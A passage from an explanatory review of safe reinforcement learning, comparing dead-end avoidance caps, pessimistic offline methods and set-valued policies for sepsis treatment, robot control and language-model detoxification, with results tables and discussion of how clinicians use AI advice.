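| No safety limit | 12.6 | 75.3% | 12,375 |
| Penalty on the worst outcomes | 7.8 | 5.5% | 5,739 |
| Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |

Recovery RL was fairly safe here but hardly did the task, and the new method earned about twelve times as much reward with fewer violations. The new method's advantage was smaller on other tasks. With a car-like robot, the penalty method ended with a higher reward than the new method (18.7 against 15.4) and fewer violations in testing (3.5 per cent of episodes against 9.1), but it had 6,199 violations during training, against 786 for the new method. With a four-legged robot, the new method earned no more than Recovery RL and less than half as much as the learner with no safety limit.

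### Robots that learn only from records

In another experiment, closer to the hospital problem, Zhang and colleagues trained a task policy entirely on past records, using the offline method IQL. They then added the recovery policy, which had also learned only from records, and tested the two together without any practice in the simulator.

| Task | Reward, IQL alone | Violations, IQL alone | Reward with recovery | Violations with recovery | Steps taken by the recovery policy |
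|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazards | 2.6 | 9.5% | 2.9 | 0% | 3% |
| Varied hazards | 18.0 | 56.5% | 19.4 | 7.8% | 24% |
| Harder course, simple robot | 12.7 | 76.0% | 9.9 | 4.0% | 32% |
| Harder course, car | 11.4 | 94.0% | 10.8 | 11.6% | 30% |
| Harder course, four legs | 18.9 | 83.8% | 9.4 | 0% | 85% |

These results fit the 2021 argument well, because the same records produced a policy that prevented most violations but not a safe policy for the task. However, unlike the recovery policy, IQL was trained to maximise the task reward, in which a violation mattered only because it ended the episode. Its failure therefore does not show that the records were too poor to produce a safe and successful policy. The recovery policy also made 85 per cent of the four-legged robot's moves, which is closer to replacing the task policy than to limiting it.

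When estimating danger, the team avoided relying on actions missing from the records, so that an untested action could not make a state look safe. But they allowed the recovery policy to try an untested action if every familiar one was dangerous, reasoning that a possibly safe action is better than one that is certain to fail. A version that could choose only familiar actions was unsafe. This approach is also sensible in medicine when every known treatment is fatal, although a doctor would need some medical reason to choose one untested treatment over another.

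### Limiting the next word

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 Fatemi and three other researchers applied the cap to this process to reduce toxic language, and called the method *rectification*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each token. The bad outcome is a finished text that is rude, disrespectful or otherwise toxic.

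People disagree about what is toxic, so the researchers relaxed the definition of a dead-end. In a *β-dead-end*, the text will turn out toxic with probability at least β. If a token leads to a β-dead-end or an immediate toxic ending with probability at least λ, the model may choose it with probability at most 1 − βλ. With β = 0.8, the model may choose a token that is certain to lead to such a state with probability at most 20 per cent. As in the medical version, capping the token's probability at 1 + Q_D\* satisfies the condition without anyone having to know β or λ.

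However, Q_D\* is almost useless here because it assumes the best possible continuation, and a writer can nearly always rescue a sentence by choosing harmless words next. A learner that takes the maximum over tens of thousands of next tokens, most of which it has never seen in that position, will also almost always find one that looks safe. The researchers therefore estimated how often a text turns toxic when the writing continues as it did in their training examples. This gives stricter caps, which still satisfy the condition.

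Zhang and colleagues chose looser caps because their robots needed room to explore and a recovery policy could take over. A language model can usually work under stricter caps because many other words remain available.

The researchers also made the cap adjustable:

cap = (1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε).

At ε = 0 this is the original rule. At ε = 0.3, a token with a 50 per cent risk of a toxic ending has a cap of 29 per cent, and the model may not use any token with a risk above 70 per cent.

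### Toxicity and fluency

To train the value network, the researchers took the openings of online comments and had a language model write ten continuations of each. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers kept the most and least toxic of each ten, about 312,000 examples in all. The value network was a small model, GPT-2, which they used to limit much larger models. The next table shows the results for GPT-2 XL on about 1,200 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

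| Setting | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| ε = 0 | 30.8% | 17.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 17.6 |
| ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 18.5 |
| ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 21.6 |

The original cap halved toxicity without reducing fluency. This is the best evidence from any of these settings that a limit proportional to the risk can work without an outright ban. Banning the riskiest tokens reduced toxicity further but made the model's predictions worse.

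In a broader test with the smaller GPT-2, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt. For toxic prompts, the share with at least one toxic continuation fell from 83.2 to 18.5 per cent at ε = 0.4. A much simpler method, which writes up to four continuations and keeps the first that a classifier accepts, lowered it to 32.2 per cent. For harmless prompts, the simpler method did slightly better, with 5.3 per cent compared with 6.0. Using both methods together lowered the share to 4.6 per cent for toxic prompts and 0.6 per cent for harmless ones.

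Human judges compared rectification with a rival method on 150 prompts. They found the rectified text less toxic in 27 per cent of cases and more toxic in 15 per cent, with no clear difference in grammar. A value network trained on one model's text can also reduce toxicity in another's. One trained on GPT-2 XL's text cut GPT-3's toxic continuations from 53.8 to 4.9 per cent at ε = 0.3.

The method was less effective against threats. At ε = 0.3, threats from GPT-2 XL fell by 51 per cent, while toxicity as a whole fell by 83 per cent. A value network cannot learn to avoid a harm that the classifier misses, and the researchers suspected that the classifier was the cause because only 0.3 per cent of its training comments were threats.

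The timing of the cap also mattered. For a prompt about a taxi driver who drives away yelling, the continuation had a toxicity score of 2.6 per cent when the cap applied from the start, and 44.1 per cent when it applied only after the model had written "I'm going to kill". A good continuation was much harder to find by then, although the sentence was not a strict dead-end.

### Language models since 2025

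The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the tool that scored their toxicity has changed. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran every older method in their experiments for *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They also survey 14 methods in the field and credit three, including rectification, with a guarantee of optimality.

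Their own method does not use a learned estimate of future harm. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, lets the model write a continuation for each version, and measures which changes reduce toxicity. It then shifts the prompt in that direction, usually fewer than four times. On four models without safety training, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the method gave the best balance of low toxicity and fluency in most settings. This approach works because the system can discard a toxic draft before anyone reads it, whereas a doctor cannot try several doses on a patient and keep the best result.

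Other recent methods still predict harm. A cap can spoil text that would have been harmless anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) address this problem by filtering out tokens according to an estimate of future safety, with a single threshold that sets an upper bound on the probability of interfering needlessly. They report that this balances safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model better than existing methods. The medical version has no such bound, and its users can only measure false alarms afterwards.

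*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee, that responses will be safe with probability 1. It treats writing a response as a decision problem with a limit on total safety cost, and trains a small network on the language model's internal representations to estimate that cost. Limiting the total keeps many small risks from adding up to a large one, as they can under separate caps. But the guarantee covers only harm that the cost function measures, so the method can still miss harm, as the classifier that saw few threats did.

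*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a relative rule. It trains a model to produce a special marker when text may be unsafe. While writing, the system keeps several candidate texts, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. It then continues with the most probable of the rest. Some candidates always survive, so the system never runs out of options as it could with fixed caps, but if every candidate is harmful, it still continues with one of them.

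Early intervention also helps models that reason step by step before answering. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that inserting the phrase "Wait, think safely" into the first few steps is enough to return a manipulated model to safe answers. Like the 2021 proposal, the method is designed to reach an acceptable level of safety rather than the maximum, but it uses a fixed phrase instead of a cap on each action. Accepting less than maximum safety leaves more of the model's reasoning unchanged.

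### Commands that cannot be undone

Software agents that delete files or send payments need a different kind of limit. If a command had a 99 per cent chance of causing disaster, a cap in proportion to risk would still let an agent run it 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent that faced the choice 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of running the command at least once. It makes more sense to ban such commands or require human approval for them.

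Developers can collect examples of disasters without causing real ones by letting an agent fail repeatedly in a test copy of a computer system. But the agent may do harm that the copy does not reproduce, such as deleting a backup that exists only on the real system. The agent can also often reach the same result through a different command, so limiting one command may not remove the danger. A system that checks the likely result would cover more of these routes than a list of forbidden commands.

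### Which successes support the limited-data argument?

The settings differ from intensive care in three ways that make avoidance easier.

| Setting | Is the bad outcome clearly labelled? | Can researchers generate data freely? | Are harmless alternatives plentiful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge game | Yes | Yes | There is always a safe move on the bridge |
| Pommerman | Yes | Yes, and the rules are known | Usually, but a corridor may leave only one |
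| Simulated robots | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Language models | Partly, because a classifier decides | Yes | Yes |
| Sepsis treatment | Death is clear, but its cause often is not | No | Often unknown |

The bridge game and Pommerman show only that avoiding failure helps. The bridge game learner could fall as often as necessary, and the Pommerman learner had a module with the game's rules built in. Both used avoidance to find a better policy sooner, not as a substitute for one.

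Rectification partly supports using the rule outside medicine. The value network learned from a fixed set of examples, but the researchers could obtain as many as they wanted and chose extreme cases. They had about 312,000 scored texts, while the Boston records contained 1,881 deaths. The value network also worked with GPT-3, which shows that estimates of danger can transfer to a new decision-maker. Transfer is easier with text, because adding a given word to a given sentence produces the same sentence regardless of which model chose the word.

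The offline robot experiment comes closest to testing the claim, since both policies learned from records and the recovery policy prevented most violations. But half of its two million steps came from random moves, which no hospital would allow. The data also lacked the hidden confounding that affects hospital records. A stronger test would train the task policy and the recovery policy on smaller and smaller samples of the same records, with safety included in both goals, to see which fails first.

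## How does it differ from searching cautiously for the best action?

Most researchers with limited records still try to find the best action, but they restrict the search to what the records can support. Some penalise actions with little evidence or keep the policy close to past decisions. Others maximise reward within a limit on harm. All these methods produce a complete policy, whereas the avoidance rule only limits a policy that comes from elsewhere.

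A single decision shows the differences. Suppose 420 patients with sepsis were in the same state. Doctors gave 400 of them a common dose, and 320 survived. They gave ten a promising dose, and nine survived. Another ten received a bad dose, and two survived. Nobody tried a fourth dose. A learner that picks the dose with the highest estimated survival rate will choose the promising one, although its true survival rate could plausibly be as low as 56 per cent.

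### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Pessimism replaces each estimate with a cautious one. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed a rule that chooses the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*:

score(a) = r̂(a) − √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

r̂(a) is the average recorded reward (here the survival rate), *n* is the number of patients who received action *a*, *k* is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated error rate. With four doses and δ = 0.05, the rule subtracts 0.08 from the common dose and 0.50 from each of the rare ones. The common dose scores 0.72 and the promising one 0.40. An untried action gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it comes last.

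Without such a penalty, more records do not always help. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any dataset size of at least 500 cases, there is a problem in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward earns almost 0.3 less on average than the best action, where rewards range from 0 to 1. This can happen even if about nine in ten of the recorded actions are the best one, because some rarely used action may look perfect by luck.

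The pessimistic rule comes with a guarantee that compares it with any action the records cover. Let *C* be 1 divided by the share of patients who received that action, and *N* the total number of patients. If *N* is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the rule's choice is worse than that action by at most

2√( C ln(2k/δ) / N ).

For a dose that one in ten of 10,000 patients received, the formula gives 14 percentage points of survival. For a dose that one in 1,000 received, it gives more than 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless. An untried dose has no finite *C* and therefore no guarantee. "As good as the best policy the data cover" thus means that the learner can compete with any recorded option, not just the usual one, but the guarantee weakens as records of that option become rarer.

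For a sequence of decisions, the learner subtracts a penalty at every step as it looks ahead, so it also lowers its estimate of a treatment that leads to rarely seen states. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that this can work even if the records cover only one best policy, which is the weakest coverage condition that Yin and colleagues list.

### Lowering the value of unusual actions

Counting cases is difficult when the state is a list of 64 numbers and no two patients are identical. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided counting by changing how the learner fits its value function. At each update, conservative Q-learning (CQL) looks for the values that minimise

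α × (average Q over the learner's actions − average Q over the doctors' actions) + ½ × (average squared error on the records).

The first part lowers the values of actions that the learner favours and raises the values of those the doctors took. The second part keeps the values consistent with the recorded outcomes. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, the records keep the values of familiar actions from shifting much, so the penalty mostly lowers overestimated values of unfamiliar actions.

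For a single decision, the minimum has a simple form. If μ(a) is the probability with which the penalty samples action *a* and π₀(a) is the doctors' probability of choosing it, then

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α × (μ(a)/π₀(a) − 1).

Suppose the penalty samples the four doses equally and α = 0.05. The value of the common dose rises from 0.80 to 0.84, while the value of the promising dose falls from 0.90 to 0.43. With α = 0.005, the promising dose would still have the higher value, 0.85 compared with 0.80, so the choice of α can determine which dose is chosen.

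CQL can overestimate the value of a particular action, as it does for the common dose. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, CQL does not overestimate the value of the learner's *policy*, but this does not show that any particular action is safe.

The penalty in a lower confidence bound shrinks as more patients receive a dose, from 0.50 for ten patients to 0.016 for 10,000. For a given α, the CQL penalty depends instead on the *share* of patients who received the dose, so a dose given to 1 per cent of patients gets the same penalty whether that is ten patients or 10,000. Kumar and colleagues note that α can be smaller when there are more data, but someone has to adjust it.

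### Staying close to current practice

Another family of methods limits the policy directly. The learner maximises estimated value while either keeping its action probabilities within a set distance of the doctors' or subtracting a penalty that grows with that distance.

This limit restricts possible improvement as much as possible harm. If a policy changes the dose for at most 5 per cent of patients at a single decision, survival can rise or fall by at most five percentage points. Most of these methods also need an estimate of the behaviour policy, which Kumar and colleagues point out is hard to obtain when the records come from many different decision-makers.

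*Safe policy improvement* makes the restriction depend on the evidence. SPIBB, a family of these methods, follows the behaviour policy wherever there are too few records. In a simple version, the learner keeps the doctors' probability for every action with fewer than, say, 20 cases, and redistributes the remaining probability among the other actions. The aim is to avoid doing noticeably worse than current practice.

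Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for CQL. With high probability,

true value of the new policy ≥ true value of the behaviour policy − ζ.

The allowance ζ is an error term, which shrinks as the number of records grows, minus the improvement estimated from those records. An improvement is therefore assured only when the estimated improvement is larger than the possible error. The guarantee also does not necessarily make the policy safe. If the doctors lose 40 per cent of patients in some state, a policy that loses 39 per cent counts as an improvement.

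### Maximising reward within a limit on harm

A *constrained decision process* has two kinds of score, a reward *r* to maximise and a cost *c* to limit. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ κ,

where κ is the highest acceptable expected cost. The benchmark is the best policy that respects the limit.

A limit on the total stops small risks from adding up unnoticed, but the total is an average over patients. If κ allows a 5 per cent death rate, a policy may let everyone die in a rare group that makes up 5 per cent of patients, as long as it saves everyone else. The security condition applies in every state, so it would restrict the fatal treatment for that group too. Limiting deaths also adds nothing when survival is the only goal, because the policy that saves the most patients already has the lowest death rate.

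Unconstrained learners sometimes recommend alarming doses. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* reports that one such learner recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for doctors. The learner changed the dose by more than 0.75 between consecutive decisions in 21 per cent of cases, while doctors did so in 2.5 per cent.

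A simple dose limit would prevent the highest doses, but some patients tolerate more than others. Killian and colleagues object more generally that constrained methods require people to know in advance what is unsafe. The avoidance rule needs only a record of which patients died, and works backward from the deaths to identify dangerous decisions. The inverse method instead infers limits from what doctors avoid. If doctors wrongly withhold a drug, the method can infer a limit on it as though it were dangerous.

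### Four doses under each rule

The table applies each rule to the four doses. The row for staying near the doctors uses a standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 0.1. The cost limit allows an estimated death rate of at most 25 per cent.

| Rule | Common dose (320 of 400 survived) | Promising dose (9 of 10) | Bad dose (2 of 10) | Untried dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | always | never | never | never |
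| CQL, α = 0.05 | always | never | never | never |
| Stay near the doctors | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% | never |
| Safe policy improvement, 20 cases | 95% | 2.4% | 2.4% | never |
| Cost limit alone | never | always | never | depends on the model |
| Avoidance rule (cap) | up to 80% | up to 90% | up to 20% | never or no limit |

The pessimistic rules choose the common dose over the promising one, which is reasonable given data from ten patients. If 90 of 100 patients had survived on the promising dose, its lower confidence bound would be 0.74 and the rule would switch to it. The cost limit does not protect against errors from scarce data, because it treats the estimate from ten patients as certain.

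Safe policy improvement continues to give the bad dose to 2.4 per cent of patients, because ten cases are too few for it to depart from current practice. Yet if that dose had a death rate of 30 per cent, eight or more deaths in ten patients would occur less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The 2021 argument is meant for this kind of evidence. The cap does not use it well either, because it permits the bad dose eight times as often as the doctors gave it. A warning that this dose is probably dangerous would help the doctor more.

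The avoidance rule also allows the promising dose without recommending it. The cap for the untried dose is zero if the learner's values start at −1, but the rule sets no limit if they start at 0.

### A guard against unfamiliar states

A sequence of common actions can still lead to a state that is unusual in the recorded data. A litre of fluid may be a common dose at any one decision, but perhaps no recorded patient received a litre at 18 decisions in a row. CQL lowers the values of unusual actions but does not directly stop the policy from reaching unusual states.

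In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a method called OGSRL to deal with both. They used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and described each patient by 13 variables, including total fluid received so far. Their reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24.

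The method first identifies the combinations of state and treatment that are common in the records. In the experiments, a combination counted as uncommon if the estimated density of similar records was below a threshold. Each step with an uncommon combination adds to a total, and the learner must keep the expected total below a limit. Further limits discourage blood oxygen saturation below 92 per cent and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The learner maximises the reward within all these limits.

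Yan and colleagues proved that a policy within the limits will, with high probability, stay inside the boundary for a chosen number of steps. They also proved that it will perform nearly as well as the best policy the data support if the learned model is accurate inside the boundary and the learner comes close to solving the problem.

In the experiments, two methods that trained on a learned model of patients without the guard almost never agreed with the doctors, and their simulated patients became so unstable that the researchers could not estimate mortality. With the guard, the full method matched the doctors' doses, within a set tolerance, 55 per cent of the time and changed doses about as smoothly as they did. It also halved low oxygen readings and reduced low urine readings by a fifth compared with standard care. Some unsafe readings remained because the limits apply to expected totals,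 not to every patient at every hour.

### Why the estimated fall in mortality is weak evidence

Yan and colleagues estimated that mortality would be 1.38 per cent under their policy, compared with 6.32 per cent under standard care, a fall of 78 per cent. No patients were treated under the policy. The estimate comes from a simulator that predicts what will happen after a dose based on what happened in similar recorded cases.

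The same kind of simulator also trained the policy. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a treatment works well, the learner will choose that treatment and the treatment will score well in the evaluation. According to the paper's appendix, the evaluation simulator learned from the complete dataset, which would include the patients set aside for testing. Repeating the training five times gave a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, but this measures variation between runs, not errors in the simulator.

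Hidden differences between patients can produce a large predicted fall in mortality that isn't real. In the earlier made-up vasopressor example, 29 per cent of all patients died but only 13 per cent of those on the low dose, because doctors gave the high dose mostly to sicker patients. A simulator built from these records would predict that giving everyone the low dose cuts mortality by 55 per cent, when it would actually raise mortality to 34 per cent. The guard would not prevent this mistake, because 500 patients in that state had received the low dose, enough for it to count as familiar.

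The estimates also show no consistent benefit from the guard. In the paper's table, adding the guard raised estimated mortality for the two methods based on CQL, from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent and from 4.81 to 5.17 per cent, although the paper's discussion reports that the guard reduced estimated mortality further. Both increases are slightly larger than the typical variation between training runs, but they come from the same kind of simulator, so they are weak evidence that the guard does harm.

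### What a 2026 benchmark found

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each patient, combining simple equations for physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's records. They trained policies on fixed sets of simulated records and tested them on ten patients with sepsis. Four of the researchers had also worked on OGSRL. The table shows the average SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better, and the share of time that blood lactate stayed below a danger level.

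| Policy | Final SOFA score | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy that produced the records | 5.16 | 100% |
| Guarded CQL, trained for each patient | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded CQL, one policy for everyone | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Ordinary Q-learning, trained for each patient | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Ordinary Q-learning, one policy for everyone | 9.34 | 78.8% |

Guarded CQL did better than ordinary Q-learning, which is evidence that caution helps. No policy in the table beat the behaviour policy, but that was a demanding standard because the behaviour policy had learned by practising freely on each patient's own simulator, which no real doctor can do. On simulators built from a second dataset, of synthetic patients with dangerously low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained for each patient kept blood pressure above the lower limit 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for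 a policy trained by practice on the same simulators. Results again varied widely between the ten patients.

Wang and colleagues did not test a dead-end method. Such a test would have to specify who chooses among the treatments that the method does not rule out. In their 2026 analysis of ICU-Sepsis, Alif and colleagues also found evidence for caution, since limiting one learner to supported actions raised its guaranteed survival rate.

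### Do cautious learners inherit the doctors' faults?

Fatemi and colleagues argued that methods which stay close to recorded behaviour may reproduce its mistakes, and that they fail to find a reliable policy when doctors did not try enough alternatives. The mathematics of CQL partly supports this. If a policy always takes an action that doctors chose with probability *p*, the penalty is α × (1/p − 1). The penalty for always choosing the best treatment is therefore greatest where doctors chose it least often, which is where they most needed correcting. The penalty is α if they chose it half the time and 19α if they chose it 5 per cent of the time.

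Experiments show the same tendency. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL to control two simulated walking robots, using records that mixed expert and random behaviour. CQL performed worse as the share of random behaviour rose.

However, a cautious learner can do far better than the average behaviour in its records. Kumar and colleagues also tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert records, using a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On one robot, a learner that copied the recorded behaviour scored 1.3 and CQL scored 92.5. In large mazes, where the learner had to combine useful parts of different recorded journeys, CQL scored about 15 and the other methods scored 0. The records had to contain those useful parts, but they didn't have to come from a single expert who could do the whole task. On purely random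 records, CQL scored only 35, 11 and 7 on three robots.

The objection therefore applies more to methods that imitate the doctors than to pessimism based on the number of cases. A learner that uses a lower confidence bound can choose a treatment that most doctors neglected, as long as enough of them used it. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that the size of the penalty connects the two approaches. With a very small penalty, the learner picks the treatment with the highest estimate, and with a very large one, it picks the treatment doctors used most often. They also proved that, for a single repeated decision, no penalty setting is ideal both when doctors usually choose the best treatment and when they seldom do.

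Avoiding dangerous treatments does not correct the doctors' omissions either. If doctors wrongly withheld antibiotics from almost everyone, a cautious learner would probably not recommend them, and a list of dangerous treatments would not show that they were missing. A doctor who knew better could still prescribe antibiotics, provided that the system did not count untried treatments as fatal.

When every recorded dose is bad, a pessimistic policy still picks the one with the best-supported chance of survival, while the avoidance rule may flag them all. A system acting alone needs a policy that always chooses a dose. A doctor may prefer the warning, because it shows that the patient is in danger and that the usual treatments are not working.

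The two approaches have begun to merge. DistDeD, the 2023 version of dead-end discovery, adds the CQL penalty to its training objective. Two of its three authors had worked on the 2021 paper that criticised staying close to recorded behaviour. The penalty guards against overestimating safety, but it can make a treatment look dangerous just because it is unusual. Applying the penalty to the four doses with the same weight of 0.05 would lower the cap on the promising dose from 90 to 43 per cent, although nine of the ten patients who received that dose survived.

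## What changes in the design of a decision system, and at what cost?

A designer who accepts the case for avoiding dangerous actions still has to decide what the system displays, how strongly it restricts the user, who makes the final choice and how to handle treatments without evidence. The designer also has to set a threshold for calling an action dangerous. Data alone can't determine that threshold, because it depends on how much people mind each kind of mistake.

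### A list of dangers or a set of good options

Instead of recommending one treatment, a system can display treatments to avoid, a set of acceptable treatments or a warning about the patient's state. The first two need different evidence. A treatment is listed as one to avoid if its risk is above a fixed limit. The acceptable set usually contains the treatments that are nearly as good as the best one, so the designer must estimate how good the best one is.

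Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed the acceptable set into what researchers now call a *set-valued policy*. It gives a set of actions for each state, and the user may take any of them. To guarantee the result, they assumed that the user always takes the worst action in the set, both now and at every later decision. If V_Π(s) is the value of state *s* under that assumption, V\*(s) the best achievable value and ε the tolerated loss, the sets are acceptable when

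V_Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε) × V\*(s)

in every state.

A simpler rule would permit any action whose value is within ε of the best, assuming perfect care afterwards. If ε is 2 per cent and a doctor picks the worst permitted treatment at each of 18 decisions, every choice multiplies the chance of survival by 0.98, and a patient who started with a 90 per cent chance ends up with 63 per cent. The stricter condition requires the losses from all the decisions to fit within one allowance, so an extra option in one state can use up the allowance needed for an extra option in another.

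Milani Fard and Pineau applied the method to a randomised trial with more than 4,000 depressed patients and 19 treatments. With no tolerated loss, the policy offered one treatment for each of four levels of severity at the trial's second step. With a tolerated loss of 2 per cent, it offered two to four. For the mildest cases, it had offered only cognitive therapy and now also offered sertraline, bupropion, and citalopram combined with buspirone. A doctor could then choose by side effects or cost.

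In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) learned sets of acceptable treatments from the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, with 25 possible dose pairs. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, half the states had more than one acceptable treatment. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the doctors' decisions scored 73.1. The best policy scored 91.6 or 92.2, depending on the estimation method, and the set-valued policy scored 84.3 or 89.7. Leaving the choice open therefore lowered the estimated value by between 3 and 8 per cent, though these estimates have the usual weaknesses of scores from past records.

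The sets were larger for healthier patients. Tang and colleagues suggested that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but their scale, which runs from −100 for death to 100 for survival, probably contributed too. Ignoring discounting, a 95 per cent chance of survival has a value of 90, so a 5 per cent margin equals 2.25 percentage points of survival. A 55 per cent chance has a value of 10, so the margin shrinks to 0.25 percentage points. Below 50 per cent the value is negative, and not even the best treatment qualifies for the set. The algorithm then used the ordinary update, which considers only the single best action. Scoring death as 0 and survival as 1 would avoid this.

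Both methods require less of the user than a single recommendation does, but they need just as much from the records because they still need V\*. Milani Fard and Pineau also proposed a set that keeps every treatment that might be the best and removes only the obviously bad ones. That is much closer to the 2021 argument, but they left it for future work.

### Caps, blocks and advice

To obey a 20 per cent cap on the probability of choosing a treatment, a doctor with one patient would have to choose at random. In a hospital, the cap can therefore only be used as a warning or to rank treatments.

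A hard block, or shield, replaces any action outside a permitted set. It suits dangers that people can define in advance. For example, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment when they examined the safety of the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The drawback of a block is that the user cannot correct a mistake in the permitted set.

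A shield can also enforce much more than safety. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy on the ICU-Sepsis simulation behind a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with one of the best ones. The policy reached the highest possible survival rate, 87.5 per cent. But building that shield requires already knowing the best treatment in every state. Gross could calculate the best treatments because the simulation's probabilities are known, while a hospital would have only estimates.

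There is some evidence that blocking people's worse options can help them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out. A neural network scored the burning tiles from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and players could choose only tiles that scored within ε of the best, apart from a small random adjustment.

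With ε at about 0.1, players did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone and 2.3 per cent better than the network playing alone. Most of the gain over unaided play therefore came from the network, which already played much better than people did. The best setting was also strict, so these results come from limiting players to nearly best actions rather than removing only a few dangerous ones. Straitouri and colleagues found this setting by testing many values of ε on real players, which in a hospital would mean experimenting on patients.

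Advice is the weakest form of control, but it still influences people. In the experiment in *Just Following AI Orders*, participants decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When they received instructions from a biased algorithm, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often in emergencies involving African-Americans.

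### Who chooses among the remaining treatments?

Leaving the choice to a person works well if that person has information the system lacks. Milani Fard and Pineau tested this with a game in which players clicked through an encyclopedia to find pages containing a target word. The computer highlighted words from its acceptable set, and players were free to ignore the highlights. For the target "marriage", the computer alone found 1.88 pages on average, people alone 1.94, and people with highlights 2.63. Two other targets showed similar gains. For "animal", where the computer was clearly worse than the players, the highlights made no significant difference.

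Doctors may also use advice without fully accepting it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports on 24 intensive-care clinicians who used an AI system that recommended sepsis treatments. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, they responded in four main ways: they ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it alongside other information, or adopted some parts but not others.

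The largest relevant experiment gives a reason to doubt that leaving more to the doctor's judgement, which is part of the appeal of avoidance, leads to better decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians one of three kinds of advice on six complex sepsis decisions. Always following the advice would have led to the best treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. Yet physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw a less prescriptive kind of advice. The researchers think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

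Doctors also seem to want help most where the systems are weakest. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used eight kinds of AI information. They concluded that such tools should focus on decisions where practice varies and give doctors new information about complex cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine fluids and antibiotics but more open to it for harder decisions, although only five of them answered these questions. Yet when the team behind the 228-physician experiment tested their system on the records of 6,928 patients, it improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases.

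There is also no agreed definition of dangerous advice. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers used a mannequin to simulate six patients with sepsis. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels given to the advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a similar simulation study, acknowledges that such labels record clinical opinion. If a system warns against something that most doctors consider normal, the warning may be an error, or it may identify a danger they had missed. A doctor who overrides every surprising warning will therefore also override the correct ones.

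### Treatments without evidence

When a doctor makes the decision, a designer can have the system allow unsupported treatments or refer them to a more experienced colleague. Blocking them is safer for a system that acts alone, as long as at least one supported treatment is tolerable.

Whichever rule the designer picks, the screen should distinguish "dangerous" from "unknown". Tang and colleagues excluded treatments that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state. Partly as a result, some of their sets skipped a dose in the middle of the range, and a doctor could easily read that gap as a warning.

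A separate label showing the number of similar cases would prevent this confusion. But in a typical ICU-Sepsis state, about 22 of the 25 dose pairs would carry the label. The designer can label fewer pairs by pooling neighbouring doses, which assumes that they have similar effects. That assumption may be reasonable for 600 and 900 millilitres of fluid, but less so for a small dose of vasopressor and none.

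### Setting the threshold

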